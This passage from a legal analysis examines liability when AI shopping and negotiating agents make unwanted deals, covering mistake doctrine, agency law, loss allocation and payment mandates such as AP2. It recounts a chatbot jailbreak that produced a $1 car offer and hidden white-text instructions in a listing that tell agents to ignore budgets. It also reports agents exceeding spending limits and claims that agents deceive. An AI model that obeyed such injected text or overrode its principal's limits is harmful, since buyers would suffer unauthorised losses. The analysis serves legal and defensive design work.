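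Even in Nevada, the buyer would have to show that the *shop's* system gave no opportunity to correct the error. Most online shops display the quantity and total before payment, so her agent could have gone back and changed the number. The section does not clearly require the shop to give that chance to a human. A confirmation prompt from her agent's provider would help prevent the purchase, but its absence does not by itself satisfy the wording of section 10.

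The Forum's reading works better if the assistant belongs to the shop, because a customer who mistypes a quantity while talking to it is dealing with another person's electronic agent in the ordinary sense.

*AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an investor called Matt Smith complained that his AI agent had bought him 72 eggs. The agent had added four cartons of 18 to the basket, although eggs were not on his shopping list, and could not explain why. Smith would have trouble using section 10 even on a generous reading, because he checked out the basket himself. If the basket listed the eggs, he had an opportunity to remove them.

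### Article 8 of the 2024 Model Law

UNCITRAL wrote article 8 of the 2024 Model Law mainly for non-deterministic AI systems, though it covers simpler programs too. The article applies to surprising outputs from systems that work as designed, and to programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders, but not to a human's typing errors.

The starting point is that a company bears the risk of what its automated system does. Article 8 makes an exception if two conditions hold:

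- the company could not reasonably have expected the system's action
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the company did not expect it.

The other party is then not entitled to rely on the action. This can defeat the whole contract or only part of it, such as a bizarre penalty clause that an agent accepted along with a sensible price.

To decide whether the company could reasonably have expected the action, a court would consider the type of deal, trade customs, the parties' earlier dealings and perhaps the information the company had about its system. The company's actual expectations would not settle the question. During the drafting, participants described an unexpected action as one that leads to a contract the company would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, if it had known of the action from the start. A price slightly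 above budget would not normally qualify.

The exception is at some risk of shrinking as people learn more about AI agents. If providers warn that their agents sometimes ignore spending limits, the supplier could argue that the hotel should have expected its agent to do so. A sensible court would ask whether the hotel could have expected an error of this kind and size, not just whether it knew that errors happen.

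UNCITRAL printed Article 8 in square brackets to show that it is optional. Many participants thought that existing law, such as the law of mistake, could deal with unexpected outputs, and that a special rule might interfere with basic concepts of national law and established trade customs. The article also departs from UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same contract law whatever medium the parties use. Others thought that some countries would find the article a useful supplement to existing law. Countries that adopt it keep their law of mistake, and parties can agree on different rules, such as those of a trading platform that reverses obvious errors.

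Article 8 would not clearly have changed the result in *Quoine*. Pulsar could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, so one condition is met. But according to UNCITRAL's guide, the other condition depends on what a reasonable person "in the same situation" as the other party would have known. If B2C2's situation includes the fact that its staff were not watching while its software traded, a reasonable person would have known nothing. If the reasonable person is assumed to be reading the orders as they arrive, the result is the same as Mance's. The second reading makes more sense, because otherwise the article would offer little protection in deals between two unattended systems.

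### The €14,000 towels

The hotel would probably have to pay for the towels under any of these rules. Its agent accepted €14 each for towels that usually cost between €13 and €16, so nothing in the price suggested a mistake. The supplier did not know about the €10,000 limit, and even a careful employee who read every message would not have discovered it.

The hotel's mistake also has little to do with the terms of the sale. The manager wrongly believed that the agent would obey its instructions, much as Pulsar believed that the exchange would keep working. An American court might call this a basic assumption, but the exchange would not be unconscionable, because the hotel would still get €14,000 worth of towels for €14,000. It is also reasonable for the hotel to bear the risk of an agent that it chose and instructed. The hotel's argument under Article 8 would fail because the supplier had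 no reason to know of the mistake.

The result might change if the hotel's agent had mentioned the limit. A message that the hotel "hopes to stay under €10,000" would not be enough, because buyers often say such things and then pay more. But if the agent had said that the manager had forbidden any order above €10,000, then accepted €14,000 two messages later without explanation, a reasonable supplier should at least have asked why. The agent's statement might also defeat the supplier's claim on the separate ground that the agent lacked authority.

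### The $1 car

In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, tried the AI chatbot that a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, used to answer customers on its website. He instructed the chatbot to agree with everything he said and to describe each answer as a legally binding offer. He then told it that he wanted a Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, and had a budget of one dollar. The chatbot agreed, but Bakke did not get the car.

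One dollar is valid consideration, so the low price is not a problem in itself. But Bakke would have had difficulty enforcing the deal, because no reasonable customer could think the dealer meant to sell the car for that amount. A court might find that there was never a genuine offer. If it did find a contract, the dealer could cancel it for mistake, since Bakke knew of the mistake and had caused it. Article 8 would lead to the same result. The uncertainty about programmers in *Quoine* does not matter here, because Bakke was a human whose knowledge a court can assess in the ordinary way.

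PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. The journalists could hardly have claimed to think this was normal business. But a customer who talks an agent into a 15% discount has only bargained well, and the seller should not be able to call the discount a mistake afterwards.

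It is harder to get out of a deal when the pricing error is smaller. Yakin's *A BMW dealer let an AI run negotiations* describes a Canadian dealer whose AI assistant, Quinn, offered a customer $27,162.79 for his used BMW, about $7,000 more than the dealer was willing to pay. The dealer tried to withdraw, and lawyers became involved. The offer was roughly a third too high, but used car prices vary, and the customer had no obvious reason to suspect an error. If he accepted a definite offer before the dealer withdrew it, the dealer probably could not avoid the contract under English-style mistake law.

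An American dealer would have a better chance of cancelling the sale. In *Donovan v. RRL Corporation* (2001), a Californian dealer's newspaper advertisement offered a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995 because of the newspaper's errors, which the buyer did not know about. The California Supreme Court found that there was a contract, but let the dealer cancel it because the mistake was made in good faith and enforcing the sale would have been unconscionable. A court might be less sympathetic to a dealer that let a chatbot set prices without any checks, because it could decide that the dealer had accepted the risk.

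### Hidden instructions in a listing

A seller can also cause the error deliberately. An online listing for a blender might contain white text on a white background, invisible to human visitors, telling AI agents to ignore their budgets and order ten. If the buyer's agent obeys, the buyer receives ten blenders.

This is the strongest of the three cases for the buyer. The seller knew that the order did not reflect what the buyer wanted, because the seller had written the text to produce that result. Under the American rule, the seller's fault caused the mistake. Even the majority's approach in *Quoine* should help the buyer. The majority wrote that it is enough for a programmer to foresee that a mistake might arise and to design the program to exploit it, and this seller did both. The buyer would need to rely on that wording rather than the majority's "only ever" wording, because the hidden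 text could also work on a buyer who was not mistaken, such as a café that really wanted ten blenders.

The seller might argue that hidden instructions are a well-known danger, so the buyer could reasonably have expected the agent to follow them. If a court accepted this, the first condition of article 8 would not be met, even though the seller had acted dishonestly. The buyer would then have to rely on other law, which article 8 preserves. Fraud is the obvious choice, but it normally requires a false statement, and "order ten" is an instruction. A court could still find that the seller acted deceptively by disguising an instruction to the buyer's software as part of a product description.

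The buyer is in a weaker position if someone else planted the text, for instance in a customer review that the seller had not read. Article 8 covers interference by outsiders, but the seller may still rely on the order unless the seller knew or should have known that the buyer did not expect it. An order for ten blenders sent to a café would probably not raise suspicion, but one for five hundred sent to a one-bedroom flat should.

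## Whether agency law applies, and who should bear the loss

If the hotel had sent a human employee to buy the towels, its lawyers would probably have started by asking whether the employee had authority to spend €14,000, not with the law of mistake. Agency law has detailed rules for answering that question. Lawyers disagree about how many of those rules work for AI agents, and about who should pay when software makes a deal that its principal did not want.

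### When an employee overspends

An employee has *actual authority* to do what the employer has asked for and whatever else the employee reasonably understands the employer to want. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and says it must reach an office about 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although the postal service would have charged $75. The boss set no budget and stressed the urgency, so the assistant probably had authority to choose the most expensive service. The hotel's employee could not make this argument, because the manager set a limit of €10,000.

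But the supplier cannot see the manager's instructions. The deal still binds the hotel if the employee had *apparent authority*, meaning that the hotel's conduct led the supplier to reasonably believe that the employee could make the deal. Giving someone the title of purchasing manager would normally be enough, as would paying for earlier orders of a similar size. The employee's own assurances would not be enough, because the belief has to come from the principal's conduct. A supplier that has heard about the limit cannot reasonably believe that the employee may ignore it. Desai and Riedl explain that without apparent authority, principals could disown their unprofitable deals.

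A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. The deal then binds both sides as if the employee had been authorised from the start. The hotel could ratify the purchase by saying so, or by putting the towels in its bathrooms after the manager had seen the invoice. It would need to know the important facts first, and it could not keep the towels while ratifying only €10,000 of the price.

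Legal agents owe their principal a duty to put the principal's interests ahead of their own, take reasonable care, stay within their authority, pass on useful information and keep the principal's money separate from theirs. In return, the principal must reimburse them for what they spend within their authority. An employee who ignores a spending limit may have to compensate the employer.

The employee may also be liable to the supplier. An agent who makes a contract for a principal implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so, and the supplier can sue them for breaking that promise if the contract does not bind the principal. An agent who hides that there is a principal, or does not say who it is, becomes a party to the contract, because the supplier could not check whether the principal was able to pay. A supplier that acts reasonably therefore nearly always has someone to sue,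 which is hard to reproduce when the agent is software, because software has no money.

### An instrument of its user

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) limits agency to people and other legal persons who have agreed to it. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) quotes the Restatement's comments that inanimate objects and animals cannot be agents, and that a computer is not an agent "because it is not a person".

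Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting that *Restatement*, applies it to AI agents in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). Eliza Mik, one of the critics of the *Quoine* trial judgment, summarises the article in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026). DeMott describes an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". It is not the legal agent of either, however independently it works. It cannot consent to an agency relationship, owe anyone loyalty or pay damages. She also warns against using the terms of agency law where the conditions that give them their meaning are absent.

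This does not excuse the hotel from paying. Seng and Tan repeat an example from the *Restatement* in which a man trains his dog to fetch beer from a shop, and pays the shop later. The dog is not his legal agent, but he owes the money because he is buying beer through the dog. Seng and Tan explain contracts made by vending machines and car park ticket machines in the same way. On this view, the hotel bought the towels itself, using a tool, and the €10,000 limit was a setting that failed rather than an order that someone disobeyed. Article 7 of the 2024 Model Law would probably also treat the hotel as the buyer.

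The comparison with a dog is imperfect because a dog cannot negotiate. A tool's user normally decides what the tool does, but the hotel's agent chose the supplier and agreed the price. Seng and Tan (2021) replied to this kind of objection that even unpredictable software stays within parameters that humans have set. That reply is less convincing now. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2026), considers it no longer accurate to describe AI agents as machines that merely respond to their programming, since they can already deceive people and strategically withhold information. DeMott's argument is stronger because it depends on legal status and not on technical limits. It establishes that the hotel is the buyer, but it does not explain why the hotel should bear every loss from the agent's unexpected actions.

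### Apparent authority without an agent

DeMott thinks apparent authority could still provide "anchor points for liability" when a company presents a tool to the outside world. The doctrine protects people who cannot find out what a principal has authorised. A supplier that receives an AI agent's offer is in that position, because it knows neither the agent's instructions nor whether the software is working properly.

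Mik doubts that the doctrine of apparent authority is necessary, because if an AI agent is a tool, its user is already responsible for what it does. She also doubts that the doctrine fits. It depends on what the counterparty believes about an agent's powers, so the counterparty has to perceive the agent and the principal as separate entities. If Mik dealt with a shopping bot on Amazon's website, she would see herself as dealing only with Amazon. The tribunal in *Moffatt* similarly treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website. Mik thinks the doctrine would be even harder to apply if the software ran invisibly in the background, or if two AI agents dealt with each other.

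Mik's objection is convincing for shops' chatbots but weaker for a buying agent that introduces itself as the hotel's purchasing assistant, because a supplier may well wonder what such an assistant is allowed to buy. In arguing that the doctrine is redundant, she also overlooks that it usefully limits liability as well as creating it. If a human employee offered the supplier the hotel building in exchange for the towels, the offer would not bind the hotel, because no supplier could reasonably believe that the hotel had authorised it. If a user were responsible for everything its tool did, the same offer from the hotel's software might bind it.

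Courts can keep this limit without imagining a second entity, because the objective theory of contract lets a judge ask whether a reasonable supplier would have understood *the hotel* to be offering its building. The same test works for a deal between two AI agents, even if nobody formed a belief about the deal.

### What the software knew

Agency law normally treats a principal as knowing what its legal agent knows, if the facts matter to the agent's work. If this rule applied to software, it would help the hotel that offered ten times too much for its towels, provided the supplier's AI agent had noted the mistake in its written reasoning.

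According to Mik, DeMott thinks that applying this rule to AI agents could "simplify litigation", because it is hard for outsiders to prove what a company knew. But DeMott also counts the rule among the problematic consequences of treating AI agents as legal agents. It could treat a company as knowing every material fact its software had processed, and perhaps every fact the software could have inferred. An AI agent might load hundreds of pages of a supplier's website in a minute, including one that admits a defect in the towels. A human buyer would probably have missed that page, but the hotel would legally count as knowing about the defect.

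Mik adds that the rule was designed for knowledge in human brains, and that "knowledge" is difficult to extract from a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Kolt writes that what an AI agent knows, and whether it reports this accurately, is an open scientific question.

A court could avoid most of these difficulties with a narrower rule that treats the supplier as knowing only what its agent had recorded about the deal, such as the note about the hotel's mistake. Such notes are imperfect evidence, since a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. The rule would also give companies a reason to stop keeping the notes, unless judges were willing to draw conclusions from missing records.

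### Borrowing the rules of agency

Some scholars would apply more of agency law. Chopra and White argue in *Artificial Agents* that courts could treat software as a legal agent without making it a legal person. They cite Roman law, under which a slave was not a legal person but could make contracts for a master. The software would have authority to make the contracts that its user had permitted and given it the means to make.

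Chopra and White answer several objections to this idea. English and American law do not require a contract between a principal and an agent, so it does not matter that software cannot make one. Under the objective theory, the right outward behaviour is enough, even if software does not understand promises. They concede that the rule requiring an agent to be of sound mind would need adapting.

Treating the software as a tool or as a legal agent leads to the same result in the original towel deal, because the supplier did not know about the limit and could rely on apparent authority. If the supplier had reason to doubt the agent's authority, the hotel could disown the purchase under Chopra and White's approach, but a strict version of the tool theory would hold the hotel to it. The supplier could not sue the software for exceeding its authority, but Chopra and White think this is a small loss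 because people rarely bring such claims.

Desai and Riedl, by contrast, treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, and do not want to apply it directly to software. The threat of damages may keep an employee honest, but it does not deter a program. A program can be easier to constrain in other ways. AI agents often act through APIs, the interfaces through which programs request services from each other, and a shop's API can refuse any order that does not identify the principal. The program then has to identify the principal to place an order, whereas a human agent could disobey an instruction to do so. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train AI agents to be loyal to their users and to avoid conflicts of interest, which they think current training neglects.

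Kolt uses agency law in a similar way but is less optimistic about controlling the software. He considers an instruction to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. It does not specify the website, the product or how to market it. A human agent would have to interpret it reasonably, and sometimes ask what the principal meant. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they ask more often. But he doubts that incentives, monitoring and penalties will work as well on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions people cannot interpret.

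If these methods work, fewer hotels will receive unexpected invoices. They do not determine who pays the ones that still arrive.

### The cost of preventing an overspend

One way to decide who should pay is to ask who could have prevented the loss most cheaply. Suppose the hotel's agent has a 1% chance of overspending by €4,000 on an order, which is an expected loss of €40 per order. The hotel can prevent it with a reliable spending cap that costs €20 per order. The supplier can prevent it by phoning the manager to confirm, which costs €200 in staff time and delay.

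The cap costs €20 and the call costs €200, and either would save €40, so only the cap is worth buying. If the hotel bears the loss, it has a reason to buy the cap. If the supplier bears the loss, it will accept the risk instead of calling, and probably raise its prices by about €40 per order. The hotel then has no reason to buy the cap, although the two companies together would be better off if it did.

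The answer changes if the supplier's software can spot the anomaly for €5, perhaps because the hotel's agent mentioned its limit during the negotiation.

| Who bears the loss | What that company does | Cost per order to both together |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel | Buys the €20 cap | €20 |
| The supplier, if checking costs €200 | Accepts the risk | €40 |
| The supplier, if checking costs €5 | Checks every order | €5 |

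This assumes that the €5 check catches every overspend. If it catches only half of them, it costs €5 and leaves an expected loss of €20, for a total of €25, and the cap is better again. The check is better than the cap only if it catches more than 62.5% of overspends.

Allen and Widdison made the same point without numbers. They thought that the person who uses a computer is usually, but not always, best placed to control the risk. If a vending machine dispenses two drinks for the price of one, the customer can see that something has gone wrong and can avoid the loss more easily than the owner can.

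The legal rule matters less if the companies can bargain. A supplier that bears the risk could offer a €30 discount to hotels with spending caps. The hotel would gain €10 after paying €20 for the cap, and the supplier would gain €10 by giving up €30 to avoid an expected loss of €40. Regular trading partners might arrange this, but two AI agents making a one-off deal probably would not.

The arithmetic also treats the €4,000 as a loss to the two companies combined. That is right if the towels are worth only €10,000 to the hotel and another buyer would have paid €14,000 for them. If they were worth €10,000 to everyone, the overspend would move €4,000 from the hotel to the supplier. Preventing the overspend would still be worth €20 to the hotel, but the two companies combined would gain nothing.

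### Which deals should bind the principal

Scholars have proposed several rules for deals that an AI agent makes against its principal's wishes. The table shows which company would bear the loss under each rule. When the supplier bears it, the supplier has to take the towels back and give up its profit.

| Deals that bind the hotel | Supplier could not have known of the error | Supplier should have noticed the error |
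|---|---|---|
| All of them | Hotel | Hotel |
| Only those that its instructions allow | Supplier | Supplier |
| Those within actual or apparent authority | Hotel | Supplier |
| Only those that it could have foreseen | Hotel if it could have foreseen the deal, otherwise supplier | Hotel if it could have foreseen the deal, otherwise supplier |

Holding the hotel to every deal is the simplest rule. It requires no change to contract law, and it gives whoever deploys an AI agent a strong reason to test it. But Allen and Widdison found it "unnecessarily harsh", because it would bind traders to any message their computers could produce. Chopra and White note that it is stricter than the rule for human agents. Holding the hotel to every deal would also leave the supplier with no reason to make a €5 check.

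Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, appear to support a rule of this kind. They argue that AI programs lack human intentions, so courts should hold the people who use them to objective standards, such as reasonable care. A principal should not be able to object that it did not know what its AI agent was doing. They reason that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with software. This is a good reason to treat users of human and AI agents alike, but not to treat users of AI agents more harshly. A hotel with a human buyer can escape a deal if the supplier knew the buyer was exceeding a limit, and a hotel with an AI agent should be able to do the same.

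Binding the hotel only to deals its instructions allow would protect it well but harm suppliers, which can't read those instructions. Every supplier would need to make the €200 call or charge for the risk. A dishonest hotel could also invent a limit after prices fell. Allen and Widdison's most restrictive option, refusing to enforce a computer's deal unless a human intended each step, would cause similar problems on a larger scale.

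The main difficulty with a foreseeability rule, as with article 8 of the 2024 Model Law, is deciding how precisely the hotel must have foreseen the error. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* addresses a similar problem in negligence law, where a developer may argue that nobody could have foreseen how its AI agent injured someone. It argues that developers should not escape responsibility just because the particular chain of events was novel or obscure.

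Even a well-drafted foreseeability test depends only on what the hotel could foresee. The supplier did not choose the hotel's software and cannot inspect it, so it should not lose a sale merely because the hotel was surprised. Article 8 avoids this by also requiring that the supplier knew, or should have known, that the deal would surprise the hotel. Chopra and White reach a similar result through the objective theory. They would hold a user to deals its software made independently, but not to erratic ones that no reasonable counterparty could think the user would accept.

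The apparent authority rule divides the loss most sensibly, whether courts call it that or rely on the objective theory. The hotel pays for hidden errors, which it can prevent with a cap, and the supplier pays for errors it should have noticed. The rule's weakness is the cost of deciding which errors a supplier should have noticed, especially if no human at the supplier was watching.

### Making the provider pay a share

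The hotel can owe the supplier €14,000 and still recover some of it from the provider. According to Seng and Tan, Chopra and White's later work distinguishes three causes of error. If a user gives the agent the wrong rule, for example by typing €100,000 instead of €10,000, the user should bear the loss. If the agent extends its rules to a deal the user would have refused, or if it malfunctions, the user or the counterparty should bear the loss at first, then recover it from the company that runs the agent. Seng and Tan agree that the company should pay for malfunctions, but think courts can achieve this without calling the software a legal agent.

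It may be hard to say what counts as a malfunction in a language model. If an agent ignores its spending limit once in a hundred orders, the provider might call this the normal performance of an imperfect product. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a different test for torts, based on whether the user employed the system purely as a tool, the two planned together, or the system drifted away on its own. The towel deal looks most like drift, since the manager gave a clear limit and took no further part.

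There is also an economic argument for making the provider bear part of the loss. Suppose its agents place 10,000 orders a year like the hotel's. About 100 will go wrong, at a total cost of €400,000. An improvement that costs €50,000 and prevents half of these errors would save €200,000. No single hotel would pay for it, because each would save only €20 per order. But if the provider covered every loss in full, hotels would have little reason to set limits carefully, so it makes more sense for the provider to pay only a share.

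Providers are unlikely to volunteer to bear the loss. Desai and Riedl expect providers' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do. A large hotel chain might negotiate better terms, but a consumer could not.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model laws, published model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. The rules attribute an assistant's acts to the consumer who uses it, but preserve the consumer's ordinary rights and impose duties on the assistant's supplier, such as disclosing conflicts of interest. Under EU law, those ordinary rights include withdrawing from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. If a European consumer's agent ordered 100 mugs instead of one, the consumer could usually send them back, whatever had caused the mistake. The hotel has no such right because it is a business.

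### Giving the AI agent its own money

The supplier could also recover its loss from the AI agent itself if the law made the agent a legal person with its own assets. Companies are legal persons, and ships are too for some purposes.

Allen and Widdison considered three reasons for extending this status to computers: a computer might morally deserve it, people might already regard the computer as the one making deals, or granting it might be convenient. They set the moral reason aside because a trading computer has no interest of its own in its trades. They thought the second reason would probably grow stronger as computers developed trading strategies. The third raised practical problems. It is unclear whether the "person" would be the hardware or the software, which could be spread over several sites. Computers would also need a public register, and traders willing to pay for one could more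 cheaply sign an agreement to honour automated deals. Chopra and White add that a system made of many copies of one program could count as one person or as many.

Limiting suppliers' claims to the agent's own assets would also weaken the hotel's incentive to prevent overspending. Suppose the hotel gives its agent a fund of €500, and the law lets suppliers claim only against that fund when the agent overspends. The hotel would lose at most €500, and the supplier would bear the other €3,500. The hotel's expected loss would fall from €40 to €5, so it would no longer have a reason to buy the €20 cap. Compulsory insurance could protect the supplier, but the insurer would then have to make sure that the hotel took care.

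*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) says that in several US states an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company is the legal person, so it owns the assets and owes the debts. The paper opposes going further and making the AI system itself a legal person. It argues that courts can use existing law to attribute the system's conduct to the people behind it, and that this achieves the practical aims of personhood.

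Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein want AI systems to have contract rights for a different purpose, which is to make conflict with humans less likely. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) considers future AI systems that are as capable as humans and pursue goals that humans do not share. It models the relationship as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side does best by disempowering the other. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue, the two sides could profit from many small trades, and each would have more to lose from a conflict. The argument assumes that the AI systems have goals that property can help them achieve, so it has little bearing on a shopping agent that buys towels for a hotel and keeps nothing for itself. It also assumes the courts remain strong enough to enforce contracts against both sides.

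The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding anyone responsible (article abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, 2026). For two thousand years, she writes, nonhuman legal persons such as companies, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such human behind it. Making it a legal person would provide only "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation".

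Rajagopalan finds existing liability law weakest where nobody can identify the developer or the user. She proposes an alternative based on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and road hauliers. It would require registration, identification, verification, proof of the means to pay, records over the agent's lifetime and a way to suspend the agent. Much of this would be excessive for the hotel, since the supplier knows who bought the towels and the hotel knows who provides its agent. But if the hotel goes bankrupt before paying the invoice, proof of the means to pay would help the supplier more than any theory of whose agent the software was.

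## Software that records authority and enforces performance

A supplier selling to a hotel through an AI agent faces two separate risks, that the manager may not have approved the purchase and that the hotel may not pay, and different software addresses each. A *mandate* is a signed digital record of what a principal has authorised an AI agent to buy or pay. Escrow accounts and similar systems hold money or block actions that would break the agreement, which makes it harder to avoid paying or delivering.

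### How a payment mandate works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for online authentication. The alliance's head, Andrew Shikiar, argues in *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026) that agents will need human authorisation and limits that others can verify cryptographically.

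AP2 relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and by what method, and goes to the companies that handle the money. These include the "credential provider", such as a digital wallet, which holds the user's card details. A mandate is "open" while it only sets limits on a future purchase, and "closed" once it refers to a particular purchase.

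A user who is present can approve the finished basket and sign closed mandates directly, much as in an ordinary online checkout. If the user wants the agent to buy a pair of shoes for at most $200 in their absence, the process has more steps:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates that state the shoe, the permitted shops and the maximum price.
2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that no language model controls, shows the user these limits. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so a thief without the agent's secret key cannot use them.
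3. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the shop sends it a signed description of the basket.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket. Both contain a fingerprint of the shop's description, which stops anyone from attaching the payment to a different basket.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandates against the user's limits and releases a token that the shop can use to collect the money.
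6. The shop checks the signatures, the fingerprint and the limits in the open checkout mandate. It then asks its payment processor for the money, and the processor checks the payment mandates as well.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

All these checks must run in ordinary deterministic code. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent, so they treat every AI agent as a potential attacker.

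This would have prevented some of the mistaken purchases discussed earlier. The quantity has to match exactly, so a mandate for one self-heating mug does not cover 100, and a mandate for one blender does not cover ten, whatever hidden text the seller puts in the listing. A dishonest seller might skip its own check, though, and the buyer would then depend on the credential provider to enforce the maximum price.

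### The towel deal with a mandate

Suppose the hotel's manager had signed open mandates before the agent started negotiating for towels.

| The manager's limit | Who checks it | The €14,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| One of two named suppliers | Supplier | Passes |
| 1,000 towels from three listed models | Supplier | Passes |
| No more than €10,000 | Credential provider and payment processor | Fails |

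The credential provider would have withheld the token, and the agent would have had to find cheaper towels or ask the manager to approve the higher price.

That stops the payment, but the hotel might still be bound by the contract. AP2's standard limits for a checkout mandate cover the merchant and the items, not the price, so the supplier need not see the €10,000 limit, which helps the hotel negotiate. But if the two agents had already agreed on €14,000 by message, a court could find that the contract existed before anyone checked a mandate, and that the hotel had failed to pay.

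The hotel could reply that a supplier who requires a mandate before completing a sale cannot reasonably treat earlier messages as final. This is a good argument, but the hotel would be safer if its agent began each negotiation by stating that no order binds the hotel without a valid mandate. If the supplier agreed, that rule could also serve as the parties' procedure for attributing orders to the hotel.

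Another problem is that the supplier in the original story sent an invoice, as business suppliers often do. Without a payment at checkout, nobody would have checked the €10,000 limit before the towels arrived. AP2 allows new kinds of limit, so the hotel could add a price limit to the checkout mandate. A supplier whose software does not recognise a limit must treat the order as failing it. The supplier would then see the hotel's maximum, but only after the agents had agreed on a price.

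An agent could also exceed the budget by placing several orders that are each within it. With one €10,000 mandate, it might order €8,000 worth of towels from each of two suppliers at the same time. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids agents to do this, but it permits rather than requires the companies that handle the money to reject the second order. It therefore suggests that ordinary code, not the language model, should control the agent's signing key.

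### What the records prove in a dispute

If the hotel and the supplier disagree later, they can collect the mandates and receipts, recompute the fingerprints and check whether everything matches. AP2's designers say the records can then serve as evidence of what the user and the other participants saw. Both sides could quickly tell from them whether the manager set a limit of €10,000 and whether the supplier's basket cost €14,000. AP2 does not cover how to resolve the dispute or how long anyone must keep the records.

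A valid mandate also does not prove that the user wanted what it describes. The agent drafts the mandate, and a hurried manager may approve one that lists the wrong towels. A court would probably treat that mandate like any other document that someone signed without reading carefully.

A signature's value as evidence also depends on who signed. In one version of AP2, the user signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank. In another, the agent's provider signs after the user approves the limits on the provider's screen. If the user later says the screen never appeared, the main evidence against them comes from the provider, which may have an interest in the outcome.

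When a company is the buyer, a signature doesn't show whether the person who approved the mandate was allowed to spend the company's money. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that current agent protocols in general can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. Like Rajagopalan, Blycha and colleagues want a registry, and theirs would tie each agent to a legal person. In the towel deal, apparent authority would usually protect a supplier that received a valid mandate from the hotel's purchasing manager.

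PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a framework that would let participants in a card payment see what the consumer authorised an agent to do. Merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange this information today. The framework could be most useful to card issuers, which have to decide whether to refund customers who complain that an agent bought the wrong thing.

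How much the EMVCo framework could prove depends on who creates the information and whether they sign it. A shop's unsigned note that "the customer authorised this" is only the shop's claim, whereas the user or the agent's provider signs an AP2 mandate. Neither would show that the goods arrived in good condition, and the contract's legal terms may need a separate record, such as the one the Legal Context Protocol offers.

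Payment companies are also trying to connect the competing systems. Without that connection, a limit that a user sets in one system might be unreadable in another. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that the three companies want to simplify agents' payments for service providers, agent platforms and marketplaces while keeping safeguards.

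Mandates do not record why an agent made a purchase. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that providers keep logs of what an agent did, when and why. A log showing that the hotel's agent had read the €10,000 limit and ignored it would help the hotel in a claim against the provider.

### Escrow and smart contracts

Even a perfect record of the hotel's approval would not make the supplier deliver. The traditional solution is escrow, in which a neutral party holds the buyer's money until an agreed condition is met. The locked account mentioned earlier works this way, and it could also return the hotel's money if the towels did not arrive by an agreed date.

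A smart contract can replace the escrow holder with a program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls. Once the hotel has sent its money to the program, it cannot take the money back just because it has changed its mind.

But the program cannot inspect towels. If the carrier sends a message that a box has arrived, the program might pay even if the box contains rags. To avoid this, the parties could appoint an inspector, whom both would then have to trust. A smart contract also controls only what happens on the blockchain, so it cannot stop an AI agent from emailing a confidential document to a stranger.

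### Proof-Carrying Contracts

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a way to control an agent's other actions too. They observe that instructions, company policies and contract terms are all text, which cannot make an agent comply. Training can make compliance more likely but cannot guarantee it.

In their system, the agent works inside a program called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only by calling the tools that the contract provides, for example to book a hotel or send a document. With each call, the agent must submit a mathematical proof that the call cannot break the contract's rules. The Airlock works out what needs proving, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

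In a proof-carrying contract, the parties state what must remain true, and the agent has to show that its next action keeps it true. A simpler system might check each call against a list of permitted actions, but whoever writes the list has to foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. It is much easier to say that the car must not crash than to list all the situations in which braking would cause a crash.

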